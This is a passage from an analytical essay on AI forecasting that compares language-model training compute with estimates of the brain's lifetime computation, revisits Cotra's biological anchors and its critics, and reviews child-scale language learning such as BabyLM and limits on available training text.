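| Lifetime | Brain FLOP/s × 10^9 s × about 1,000 | 10^27, raised to 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Formula above, 1 second to 17 minutes per attempt | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Same formula, 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, 1 to 32 years per attempt | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Formula above, 17 minutes to 12 days per attempt | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
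| Neural network, long horizon | Formula above, 12 days to 32 years per attempt | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^16 s × 10^25 FLOP/s | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra used full probability distributions in the formula, so multiplying the central values only approximates her medians. Some later summaries also give different figures. The one by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, gives 10^37 for the long horizon and a weight of 20%.

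The genome anchor is based on the small size of the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information. Evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, and perhaps engineers could likewise train a small set of parameters that controls a much larger computation. Cotra doubted that they could do this soon. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per second, compared with at most about a thousand in ordinary networks. She also thought that if the model that learns video games cost only a few million dollars, as this anchor implies, someone would probably have built it already.

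For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors over about 600 million years. She assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a small worm, about 10^4 FLOP/s. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt started instead from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They converted it into FLOP at the efficiency of the human body and got an upper bound of 2 × 10^40, about a fifth of Cotra's total. Their report is a draft, and a factor of five makes little difference on this scale. Cotra thought that engineers could probably improve on evolution, which used enormous populations and often selected animals more by luck than by ability.

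The neural network estimates may be somewhat low. In a comment on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 post by nostalgebraist, Jacob Hilton pointed out that data needs grew in proportion to P instead of P^0.8 in newer results. A model 100,000 times larger than those of the time would then need ten times the training compute that Cotra's formula gives.

Epoch AI has criticised Cotra's model for having so many free variables that it produces a very broad range of answers, which is a fair criticism of it as a forecast. The multiple k in step 3 runs from about a thousand lifetimes to 10^17. But this range also allows someone to reject the lifetime anchor and still accept step 3, as long as developers can eventually afford a larger multiple. Cotra roughly did this, putting most of her weight on requirements at least ten million times higher than lifetime computation.

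### Training runs measured in lifetimes

The table below divides the training compute of several language models by the computation a brain performs in 10^9 seconds. The GPT-3 figure uses the standard approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The other figures are estimates by Epoch AI. Where developers have disclosed enough, Epoch calculates compute from the model's size and training data, or from the chips used and the training time. Otherwise it may infer compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch checked it against known cases.

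| Model (developer) | Training FLOP | Lifetimes at 10^13 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10^17 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3 × 10^23 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.0000003 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 250 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.0000025 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2,100 | 21 | 0.21 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3,800 | 38 | 0.38 | 0.00004 |
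| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46,000 | 460 | 4.6 | 0.0005 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 | 0.0005 |

At the central estimate of the brain's speed, training PaLM had taken more than a lifetime of brain computation by 2022, and training Grok 4 took about 500 lifetimes. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's most plausible range, training Grok-3 and Grok 4 took more than four lifetimes each. Errors of about a factor of two in the training estimates wouldn't change these conclusions.

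But at 10^21 FLOP/s, the speed Dettmers argued for, Grok 4's entire training run would match less than six days of one brain's activity. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, training runs would match a full lifetime at 10^21 FLOP/s a little under five years after Grok 4.

Grok 4's training run is the largest Epoch AI lists as known, and newer models may have used more compute. But training compute doesn't rise with every release. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. These figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. The lifetime figure similarly leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain.

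Cotra's adjusted estimates are higher than the computation of a single lifetime. Training Grok 4 took half of her original median of 10^27 FLOP and a twentieth of her revised median of 10^28. But those medians assume the algorithms of 2020, and in her model, according to Epoch AI's summary, algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years. Five years of progress at that rate would reduce the medians to about 2 or 3 × 10^26 and 2 or 3 × 10^27. Grok 4's training compute is above the first and well below the second.

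A training run can also reach a brain's lifetime total with much less computation per second of experience and vastly more experience. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, each used in about two operations per token. Reading at a human pace of three tokens a second, it would use about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, some 400 times less than the central estimate for the brain. But its training compute implies that it processed more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 5,000 lifetimes of reading, which is why its total still came to 38 lifetimes of brain computation. A small network with nearly immediate feedback is also close to what Cotra thought the lifetime anchor would most plausibly require, although she didn't expect a network of that size to be enough for transformative AI.

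## What the lifetime comparison shows and does not show

Developers were using a lifetime of brain computation in a single training run by 2022, according to the central estimate of the brain's speed. This does not show whether such a run should produce adult competence, because a FLOP total measures how much arithmetic a machine did, not how useful the arithmetic was.

### An existence proof

Epoch AI describes the brain's role in Cotra's method as a "proof of concept". If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, then at least one learning process turns a newborn into a competent adult using about 10^24 FLOP, and a computer could in principle run it.

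Anyone who accepts the brain estimate can't also hold that adult competence takes 10^30 FLOP by any method. They can still hold that known methods take that much, or that building the equivalent of a newborn would. But this conclusion depends on the estimate. If the brain runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, the same reasoning gives 10^30 FLOP for a lifetime.

The proof also doesn't show how to find the process. Step 3 of the compute argument is about gradient descent on large networks, and Cotra described one way it could fail even if the brain estimate is right. Some setting of a network's parameters might make it transformative, but gradient descent might never reach it, because it could keep getting stuck at settings where every small adjustment makes the results worse. She saw no strong reason to expect this, because simple versions of gradient descent had already produced so many useful behaviours.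 She put about 80% on the algorithms of 2020 being enough with the compute in the long-horizon estimate or less, but the median of that estimate is 10^38 FLOP. The brain's example alone could not have justified her confidence, which came from experience with artificial networks.

### Three ways to spend the same budget

The image network ResNet-152 takes 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, so classifying the same picture a hundred trillion times would take 10^24 FLOP, as much arithmetic as a brain does in 32 years. The network would learn nothing from this, because classifying a picture doesn't change its weights.

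They could instead train a small network of the kind that read handwritten digits in the 1990s. With 60,000 parameters and 60,000 training images, at six FLOP per parameter per image, one pass through the images would take about 2 × 10^10 FLOP, so the budget would cover nearly 50 trillion passes. The network would learn to read digits very early, and almost all of the remaining computation would be wasted. A bigger network trained on text would do better, but the designs of that decade had trouble connecting distant words because the error signal faded on its way back through a long passage.

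Training a transformer with 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens of ordinary text uses about 10^24 FLOP. The resulting model would write fluent English and answer questions on most subjects. If the same transformer were trained on 1.8 trillion tokens of random letters, it would learn little more than how often each letter occurs.

All of these use the same amount of computation. They differ in the program and the material it learns from, and the same is true of people. The brain of a person who never encountered language in any form would still have performed about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32, but that person would not be able to hold a conversation.

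If a brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's range, GPT-3's training took about 30 lifetimes of brain computation. Cotra judged GPT-3 much less useful than a person for virtually all language-based jobs, including programming and research. So either the brain does much more than 10^13 FLOP/s, or 30 lifetimes of computation were not enough to reach human level with the methods of 2020.

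Comparisons with animals are harder to interpret. Cotra's framework implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she thought was not obviously inconsistent with the evidence. But it is hard to say what evidence would be inconsistent with it, because the ranking depends on which tasks we count. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which no mouse can do, but a mouse can find food, avoid predators and raise its young.

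### What a newborn already has

The lifetime total also leaves out everything that happened before birth. A child doesn't start from random weights. Cotra thought it likely that, over hundreds of millions of generations, natural selection had tuned the brain's layout, its development in childhood, its systems of motivation and attention, and the rules by which synapses change. On this view, 10^24 FLOP covers only the last stage of the process. Adding Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for evolution would raise the total by seventeen orders of magnitude.

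The usual reply is that a child inherits very little information. Most of what evolution contributes has to reach the child through the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. (DNA has four letters, so each takes two bits, and a byte holds four of them.) Storing the strengths of a brain's synapses would take more than 100,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't list what an adult knows, or even specify each connection in a newborn's brain. It can hold rules for growing a brain and changing it with experience, but it also has to hold the instructions for the rest of the body. Mice have genomes of about the same size, so genome size alone doesn't explain why people are more intelligent.

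The genome's small size limits how much evolution could pass on, so it is a good argument against the idea that babies are born with most of an adult's knowledge. But it is a poor answer to the worry about computation, because it doesn't limit how much searching evolution had to do. Even a short message can take a huge amount of computation to find. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, yet there are about 10^77 possible keys of that length, and trying them all would take far more computation than Cotra estimates for the whole of evolution.

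Engineers may not have to repeat that search, though. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II better than almost all human players, yet by Cotra's count its entire training run used less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems together did in one second. If engineers' methods were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and something like jellyfish. It did get some help from people, because it began by imitating games they had played. Language models likewise learn from text that people wrote, so they get some of the benefit of evolution and culture without needing a genome.

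Training might also rediscover part of what evolution found. Gradient descent makes the same kind of small correction after every example, whereas a person can work out what a fact implies and change their mind about several things at once. Cotra doubted that researchers would soon design by hand a learning rule as efficient as a person's. She thought it more likely that gradient descent would have to produce a network with its own, better way of learning, which is called meta-learning. Meta-learning had had only limited success by 2020, and she suggested that the networks might have been too small and the training tasks too short.

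The evolution objection is therefore a good reason to expect that a network starting from random weights needs more than one lifetime of computation, but it doesn't establish how much more. The network could need a few lifetimes' worth or, if engineers had to repeat evolution, something like 10^17 lifetimes' worth.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

The brain's computation may be the wrong thing to count. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that different designs for a mind use computation so differently that knowing the total for one is little help in estimating the total for another. He makes the case through an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec, set in 1988.

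Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second. He forecast that supercomputers would match this by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive around then. In the dialogue he adds that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only seven years. The same logarithmic reasoning makes the modern compute argument look robust. Supercomputers reached the target in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

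According to Yudkowsky, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for computing power. His errors on the other two could exceed a factor of ten, so his forecast could be off by more than his seven-year margin.

Yudkowsky is also confident that people who knew enough could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain, partly because chips can do far more steps in sequence. A fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones in turn, but a thousand slow ones can't generally do the work of the fast one, because in many calculations each step needs the result of the one before. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so by a rule of thumb in neuroscience, anything the brain does at the speed of perception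 must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method and still finds it useful. As his title suggests, he uses the anchors to put a rough limit on how late transformative AI could be. If a brute-force method would work with enough computation, developers should succeed by the time they can afford it. Discovering a cheaper method would only bring the date forward. Suppose the known methods need R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on. Then the requirement is

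R = min(R₁, R₂, R₃, ...),

and adding another method to the list can lower R but never raise it.

This is a good reply to the complaint that future AI may have a completely different design. It fails if the brute-force method doesn't work however much is spent on it, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't work. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with 2021 techniques, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed it would behave like GPT-4, which did not yet exist, and not much better. Karnofsky thought a design fairly close to GPT, with decades of further innovation, was a strong contender.

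So far the evidence favours Karnofsky. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that as of February 2026 progress had remained fairly smooth and measurable, with no shift of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to expect. It identifies one break in the trend, around 2024, when models began using much more computation before answering, but treats this as too small to count, which is debatable. Developers had also added a lot of reinforcement learning by then, so the success of recent models doesn't show what the exact GPT design would have done on its own.

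Karnofsky's defence also works better for the higher anchors. Natural selection produced people, so the evolution anchor is a reasonable upper limit for anyone who thinks engineers can do at least as well. The lifetime total is an upper limit only for someone who already has a learning method as good as a child's. Training PaLM in 2022 took more than 10^24 FLOP, and the model did not come close to an adult's range of abilities. Unless the central brain estimate is too low, one lifetime of computation was not enough with the methods of that time.

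### Comparing algorithms with kidneys

Cotra multiplied by a thousand because she expected to need more than one lifetime of computation. Part of her case for doing so came from comparisons between machines and organs. She estimated that engineers' designs were about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, using reference points that included dialysis machines, solar panels and the energy efficiency of a V100 chip. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quoted in 2026, David Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given a very similar estimate for the algorithms of 2000 or 2040.

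On Paul Christiano's rough figures, a dialysis machine uses about 170 watts on average to do the work of kidneys that use perhaps half a watt. That ratio, about 340, doesn't depend on AI algorithms, but the right factor for training an AI system changes as they improve. Even if they improve by only 30% a year, the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 190 in twenty years, so an estimate of 300 can't be right for 2000, 2020 and 2040 alike.

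The post treats the point as new and interesting, and asks whether everyone had missed it. But the point doesn't undermine the whole factor of a thousand, because Cotra also relied on the amounts of text and play that GPT-3 and AlphaStar had needed, which do reflect the algorithms of the time. Her model also lowers the requirement every year to allow for progress, but this only determines how quickly the requirement falls from its 2020 level. Schneider-Joseph was questioning the 2020 level itself, which the yearly adjustment can't justify.

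### Why companies had not built it already

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor so little weight mainly because no company had built a transformative model by 2020. But nobody had paid for a training run much larger than AlphaStar's, so Cotra was treating the absence of such runs as evidence that they probably wouldn't work.

The low spending of 2020 now looks like weak evidence that more computation wouldn't help. Grok 4's training run was about 5,000 times larger than AlphaStar's. Companies went on to pay for runs of this size, so they evidently had not concluded in 2020 that such runs were a waste of money. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, much of the improvement in AI since 2020 has come from building giant data centres.

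Cotra also worried about the sudden economic jump that the anchor implied. But she thought that models trained on short tasks could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work, such as customer service calls and routine programming. Companies can sell such models long before anyone has a transformative one, and use the income to pay for larger training runs. Investment can then grow in stages, which makes her 2020 worry less serious today.

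Cotra's doubts were about the range from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP. Training runs have since covered nearly all of that range, and the world economy is still not growing anywhere near 30% a year. This is better evidence than the behaviour of companies in 2020.

### Scoring the anchor

The lifetime anchor can therefore be scored as a forecast. With the algorithms of 2020, its median was 10^27 FLOP, or about 10^28 after Cotra's revision. Later training runs benefit from better algorithms, so a fair comparison has to give them credit for this. If algorithms become *a* times more efficient each year, then a run of *C* FLOP carried out *t* years after 2020 is worth

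C × a^t

in 2020 terms. The choice of *a* matters a great deal. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts Cotra's assumption at about 1.3. It also reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data and put the rate at 3.0. The table counts whole years from 2020 to each model's release.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | In 2020 terms, a = 1.3 | In 2020 terms, a = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
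| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^29 |

At the slower rate, Grok 4 passed the original median but fell short of the revised one by a factor of about five. A 2026 run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times the size of Grok 4's, would pass the revised median. At the faster rate, Llama 3.1 405B had passed the original median by 2024, and Grok 4 exceeded the revised one by a factor of twelve. Even at that rate, Grok 4 fell short of the median of Cotra's short-horizon estimate, 10^31 FLOP, by a factor of about 80.

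Neither rate is certain to apply to transformative AI. Researchers measure algorithmic progress on tasks that existing models can already do. Cotra suspected that progress towards a transformative model would be slower, because nobody can optimise directly for a result that no model has yet achieved.

Suppose, though, that a run has passed the revised median and no transformative AI has followed. By definition, the anchor gave a 50% chance that this much computation would be enough. The failure therefore rules out half of its probability and leaves the other half. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of 5%. If her other estimates made the failure almost certain, Bayes' rule gives a new weight of

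(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.026,

or about 2.6%. Someone who had started at 50% would drop to about 33%. This is a real loss of support but not a refutation, because Cotra's distribution has a long tail of much larger requirements. It would be wrong to repeat the calculation with the original median and lower the weight again. Cotra's move from 10^27 to 10^28 already took account of the failure of smaller runs, and of her doubts about somewhat larger ones.

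The anchor could also fail this test and still be right. Cotra's estimates assume that developers have suitable data and training tasks, and a company can use enough computation but train on the wrong ones. The economic effects would take time to appear, too. One route she described was a model that speeds up research, and she allowed a couple of years for the resulting technologies to raise growth. There has barely been time to tell whether a model released in 2025 will have that effect.

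Economic growth is also a poor measure of the abilities in step 5. A model could reason as well as a professional mathematician and have almost no effect on world growth, because few jobs consist of proving theorems. Even if Cotra's forecast clearly failed, we would not know from that whether the 500 lifetimes of computation used to train Grok 4 were enough for human-level language, reasoning or planning.

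## How much experience children and models need

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Deep learning has so far needed a lot of experience. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes of text, by Cotra's count. If human-level ability takes far more experience than a person gets, developers could run out of suitable data before they run out of computing power.

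### The words a child hears

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, cite estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 20 to 70 million by age ten. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite a higher estimate of about 50 million by age five, which would reach 100 million by age ten at the same pace. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, caps the training text at 100 million words.

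Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times the BabyLM limit. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on the competition's first round, puts the usual gap between models and children at three or four orders of magnitude, compared with five for Llama 3.1 405B.

These ratios somewhat overstate the difference, because children and models don't learn the same things. A ten-year-old speaks one or two languages and knows little chemistry or case law. Much of Llama's training text covered subjects that no child learns, so the total amount doesn't measure how much text a model needs just to learn English.

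### Computation per word

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in ten years, which is coincidentally about what it took to train GPT-3. The table divides each learner's total FLOP by the number of words. For the models, the total assumes six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Learner | Words | FLOP per word | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-old, low word count | 2 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^23 |
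| Ten-year-old, high word count | 10^8 | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.2 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^12 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

GPT-3 and a ten-year-old used the same total computation, but GPT-3 processed at least 2,000 times as many words and used correspondingly less computation on each. Llama 3.1 405B used about 120 times the child's total, but still at least 1,000 times less computation per word.

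The child's figure depends on the uncertain estimate of the brain's speed. Even at 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a child who hears 100 million words would use about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per word, still ten times as much as Llama. Most of this computation isn't for language, since the child is also seeing, moving and sleeping. But the comparison raises the possibility that a model could learn from far fewer words if developers used far more computation on each one.

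### BabyLM

The BabyLM competition began in 2023. Its main tracks limit training text to 100 million or 10 million words. The organisers supply a collection that includes conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may use other text if they stay within the limit.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50%. Individual people are right roughly 90% of the time, and the majority answer from a group of 20 is right 96% of the time.

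GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, had the best result of the first three rounds. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, according to Bazin and colleagues. It learned both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden in the middle of a passage, using the text on both sides. An ordinary GPT-2 model, which only predicts the next word, scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

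The small gain from ten times as much text fits a pattern that Bazin and colleagues found across several studies. Models learn much of their grammar within the first 10 million words, and often don't learn the rest even from 100 million. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored only 65% on a test of constructions that linguists think children hear too rarely to learn by example. It did barely better than chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

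Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP but did worse than both Llama and people on a set of language-understanding tasks. On a test of everyday knowledge, most models scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. One study presented at the accompanying workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer.

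The winning methods in 2025 mostly changed what the model had to predict. On the 10-million-word track, the winner for accuracy hid words more often if the model predicted them poorly. On the 100-million-word track, the winner used diffusion, a method better known from image generators, in which the model learns to restore randomly removed words. Many entrants tried presenting simple texts before difficult ones, but this hasn't reliably helped in any round.

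Progress between rounds has been slow. The 2025 accuracy winner on the larger track averaged 58.4 across the tasks, while a version of the 2024 winner that the organisers retrained as a baseline averaged 63.0. On the smaller track, the new winner beat the best baseline by one point, 58.3 to 57.3.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 round, which keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar score on that track's leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, for English, though entries could still change.

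People disagree about what the results show. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles how people learn. Bazin and colleagues stress that no model consistently reaches human level on any of the grammar tests. Both conclusions are consistent with the scores, because a model that gets 86% on a broad test has learned a lot of grammar but can still fail on the constructions that are hardest to learn.

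BabyLM models can go over the same text repeatedly, which gives them an advantage over children, who hear each sentence only once. The first two rounds did not limit the number of passes, and the organisers argued that people also keep learning from their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is a substantial assumption about how children learn, and that the organisers gave no evidence for it. Since 2025 the rules have allowed about ten passes through the text, or up to a billion words in total on the larger track.

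But BabyLM models use far less computation than a child's brain. The organisers' larger version of GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens in training. At six FLOP per parameter per token, this comes to about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, equivalent to about 20 minutes of brain activity if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, a ten-year-old's brain has done more than 250,000 times as much computation. The competition therefore doesn't test what a network could learn from the number of words a child hears if it also used a similar amount of computation to a child's brain.

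Nobody knows how to use that much computation on so little text. A larger network can memorise a small collection of text and then do badly on new sentences. In the competition, extra passes through the text improved scores in 2024, but in 2025 Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and scores on the text-only tracks.

### Learning words from one child's view

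Children don't learn from text alone. Vong and colleagues used recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video cover about 1% of his waking life in that period and include 37,500 transcribed utterances, or about 225,000 words.

The model has one network for images and another for language, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the networks so that a video frame and the words spoken at that moment get similar lists, while frames and words from different moments get dissimilar ones. The training data doesn't define the words or label the objects in the frames.

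Vong and colleagues tested their model much as psychologists test infants, by giving it a word and four pictures and counting how often it chose the right one. On frames from the child's own recordings, covering 22 everyday words, it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a similar model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, about 10,000 times as many pairs of pictures and text, scored 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the recordings so that words no longer matched what the child was seeing, their model's score fell to 26.7%.

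The model did much worse on pictures unlike the child's surroundings. In a second test, with 64 kinds of object on plain white backgrounds, it scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. Its mistakes also reflect its limited experience. It confused "hand" with "sand", because people mostly mentioned the child's hands while he was playing in sand. Some of the 64 words, including "pizza" and "kayak", had only three examples in the recordings.

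Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models can generalise meaningfully from less input than they get. The experiment supports this for linking common nouns to familiar things, but it doesn't show that a model can learn a language this way. The model learned almost no grammar, and still frames are poorly suited to teaching verbs. The model also benefited from the child's choices about where to look.

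### Why children may need less

One possible explanation is that evolution has prepared a child's brain for language. Linguists have long disagreed about whether this includes innate rules of grammar. BabyLM can't settle this, because if a model fails when trained on only as many words as a child encounters, the cause might be the lack of such rules or another flaw in the model.

Another is that children get much more information than their word count suggests. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made a well-known estimate of what they see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, the total is

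16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^7 bytes ≈ 10^15 bytes.

A training set of 10^13 tokens, at two bytes each, is about 50 times smaller than a child's experience measured in bytes. On this count, children's apparent advantage in sample efficiency disappears or even reverses.

The estimate counts raw signal, however, and most of what the eye sends each second nearly repeats what it sent the second before. A more serious objection is that blind children learn language too. They hear about as many words as other children but get no visual data, so sight can't be what makes up for the missing trillions of words. They do have touch, movement and the company of other people, so physical experience in general could still be important.

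Experiments with pictures haven't supported LeCun's case so far. BabyLM has a track in which half of the words come with images, but none of the entries in 2024 beat the organisers' baselines, and neither did the only entry in 2025. This is weak evidence, because few teams took part and the organisers supplied the images in a processed form that may have limited the models' performance.

Children also choose much of their own experience. A toddler can drop a spoon again to see what happens, whereas a language model in pre-training gets whatever text comes next. A few BabyLM teams used the model's own predictions to choose its training text, for example by concentrating on passages it predicted poorly. According to Charpentier and colleagues, this worked considerably better than having people order the text by difficulty.

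Finally, adults teach children by using simpler language, pointing at things and responding to mistakes. Simpler language doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Among the Tsimane, a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, adults rarely speak directly to small children, who learn the language anyway. But studies of English-speaking children find that they learn more from speech addressed to them than from speech they overhear.

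Feedback may matter more. In one 2025 BabyLM entry, a small model wrote endings to stories and a Llama model graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. After less than a million words of this practice, the small model made gains comparable to those from training on 100 million tokens, especially in keeping a story consistent. But the Llama model had been trained on trillions of tokens, so the experiment didn't reduce the total amount of text needed. Overall, Charpentier and colleagues found interactive training less effective than ordinary pre-training.

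None of these explanations has strong experimental support yet. They also have different consequences for the compute argument, because developers can add video, feedback and a choice of material to training without giving up gradient descent, while an advantage inherited from evolution would be harder to supply.

### A proof that learning is intractable

A more radical claim is that no realistic amount of data and computation would be enough. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024 that they had proved this mathematically. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the proof before criticising it. A problem is intractable, in the sense that matters here, if the computation it takes grows so fast with the size of the problem that even moderately large cases are out of reach. The argument goes as follows:

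1. Human behaviour consists of pairs, each made up of a situation and what a person does in it. An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw as many samples of such pairs as she likes from a distribution D.
2. Her task is to find a program of limited length that behaves acceptably slightly more often than chance. Call this task AI-by-Learning.
3. There is another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that mathematicians already know to be intractable. It also starts with samples, each pairing an input with a yes-or-no answer. Either some short program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to say which.
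4. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance. One could run it on the samples and check whether the program it found beat a coin toss.
5. So no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia, so their task must be at least as hard.

In symbols, step 2 asks for a program A such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n),

where s is a situation drawn from D, B_s is the set of acceptable behaviours in that situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and n is the size of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than every fraction of the form 1/n^d. The program also only has to be found with some modest probability. This is a very low standard, which makes the result look strong, since a task that is intractable at this standard is surely intractable at human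 level.

Guerzhoy says the mistake is in step 4. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, so the method would have to work on all of them, including ones that scramble the answers with a cryptographic function so that nobody can find the pattern. But in step 1, D is the distribution of human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour but fail on the scrambled answers, and so would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

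He shows that the argument proves too much. The mathematics doesn't depend on the pairs being situations and behaviours, so they could equally be photographs and labels. The same proof would then imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable, although neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

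One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases too. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for complicated procedures, and that learning may become easy if the data include the written steps. Without those steps, some human behaviour is unlearnable. For example, nobody could learn to predict the messages of a person who encrypts them with a secret random key, but an AI system doesn't need that ability to count as human-level.

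A successful proof would also have to account for the assumptions built into a learning method. Image networks, for instance, are designed to detect the same feature anywhere in a picture, which makes photographs much easier to learn than arbitrary patterns. Some other design might make human behaviour easier to learn too. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know of such a design, and he hasn't proved that learning human behaviour is tractable.

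His objection to step 4 is convincing. The theorem then shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known for decades. Any repaired version would also have to account for children, who acquire human behaviour from limited experience. Its defenders would need to show that engineers cannot build, or find by training, whatever evolution gives children for this purpose.

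### Whether the text will run out

No proof shows that learning is impossible, so the practical question is whether developers can get enough data. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people and compared it with the growth of training sets. They forecast that, if the trend continued, developers would be training models on roughly the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text than usual to make them cheaper to run.

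If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers split the growth evenly between larger models and more text, the amount of text they use grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. By this rough calculation, a method that learned the same amount from a tenth of the text would postpone the text shortage by nearly three years. A method that matched a child's efficiency, and so needed 100,000 times less text, would postpone it by about 14 years.

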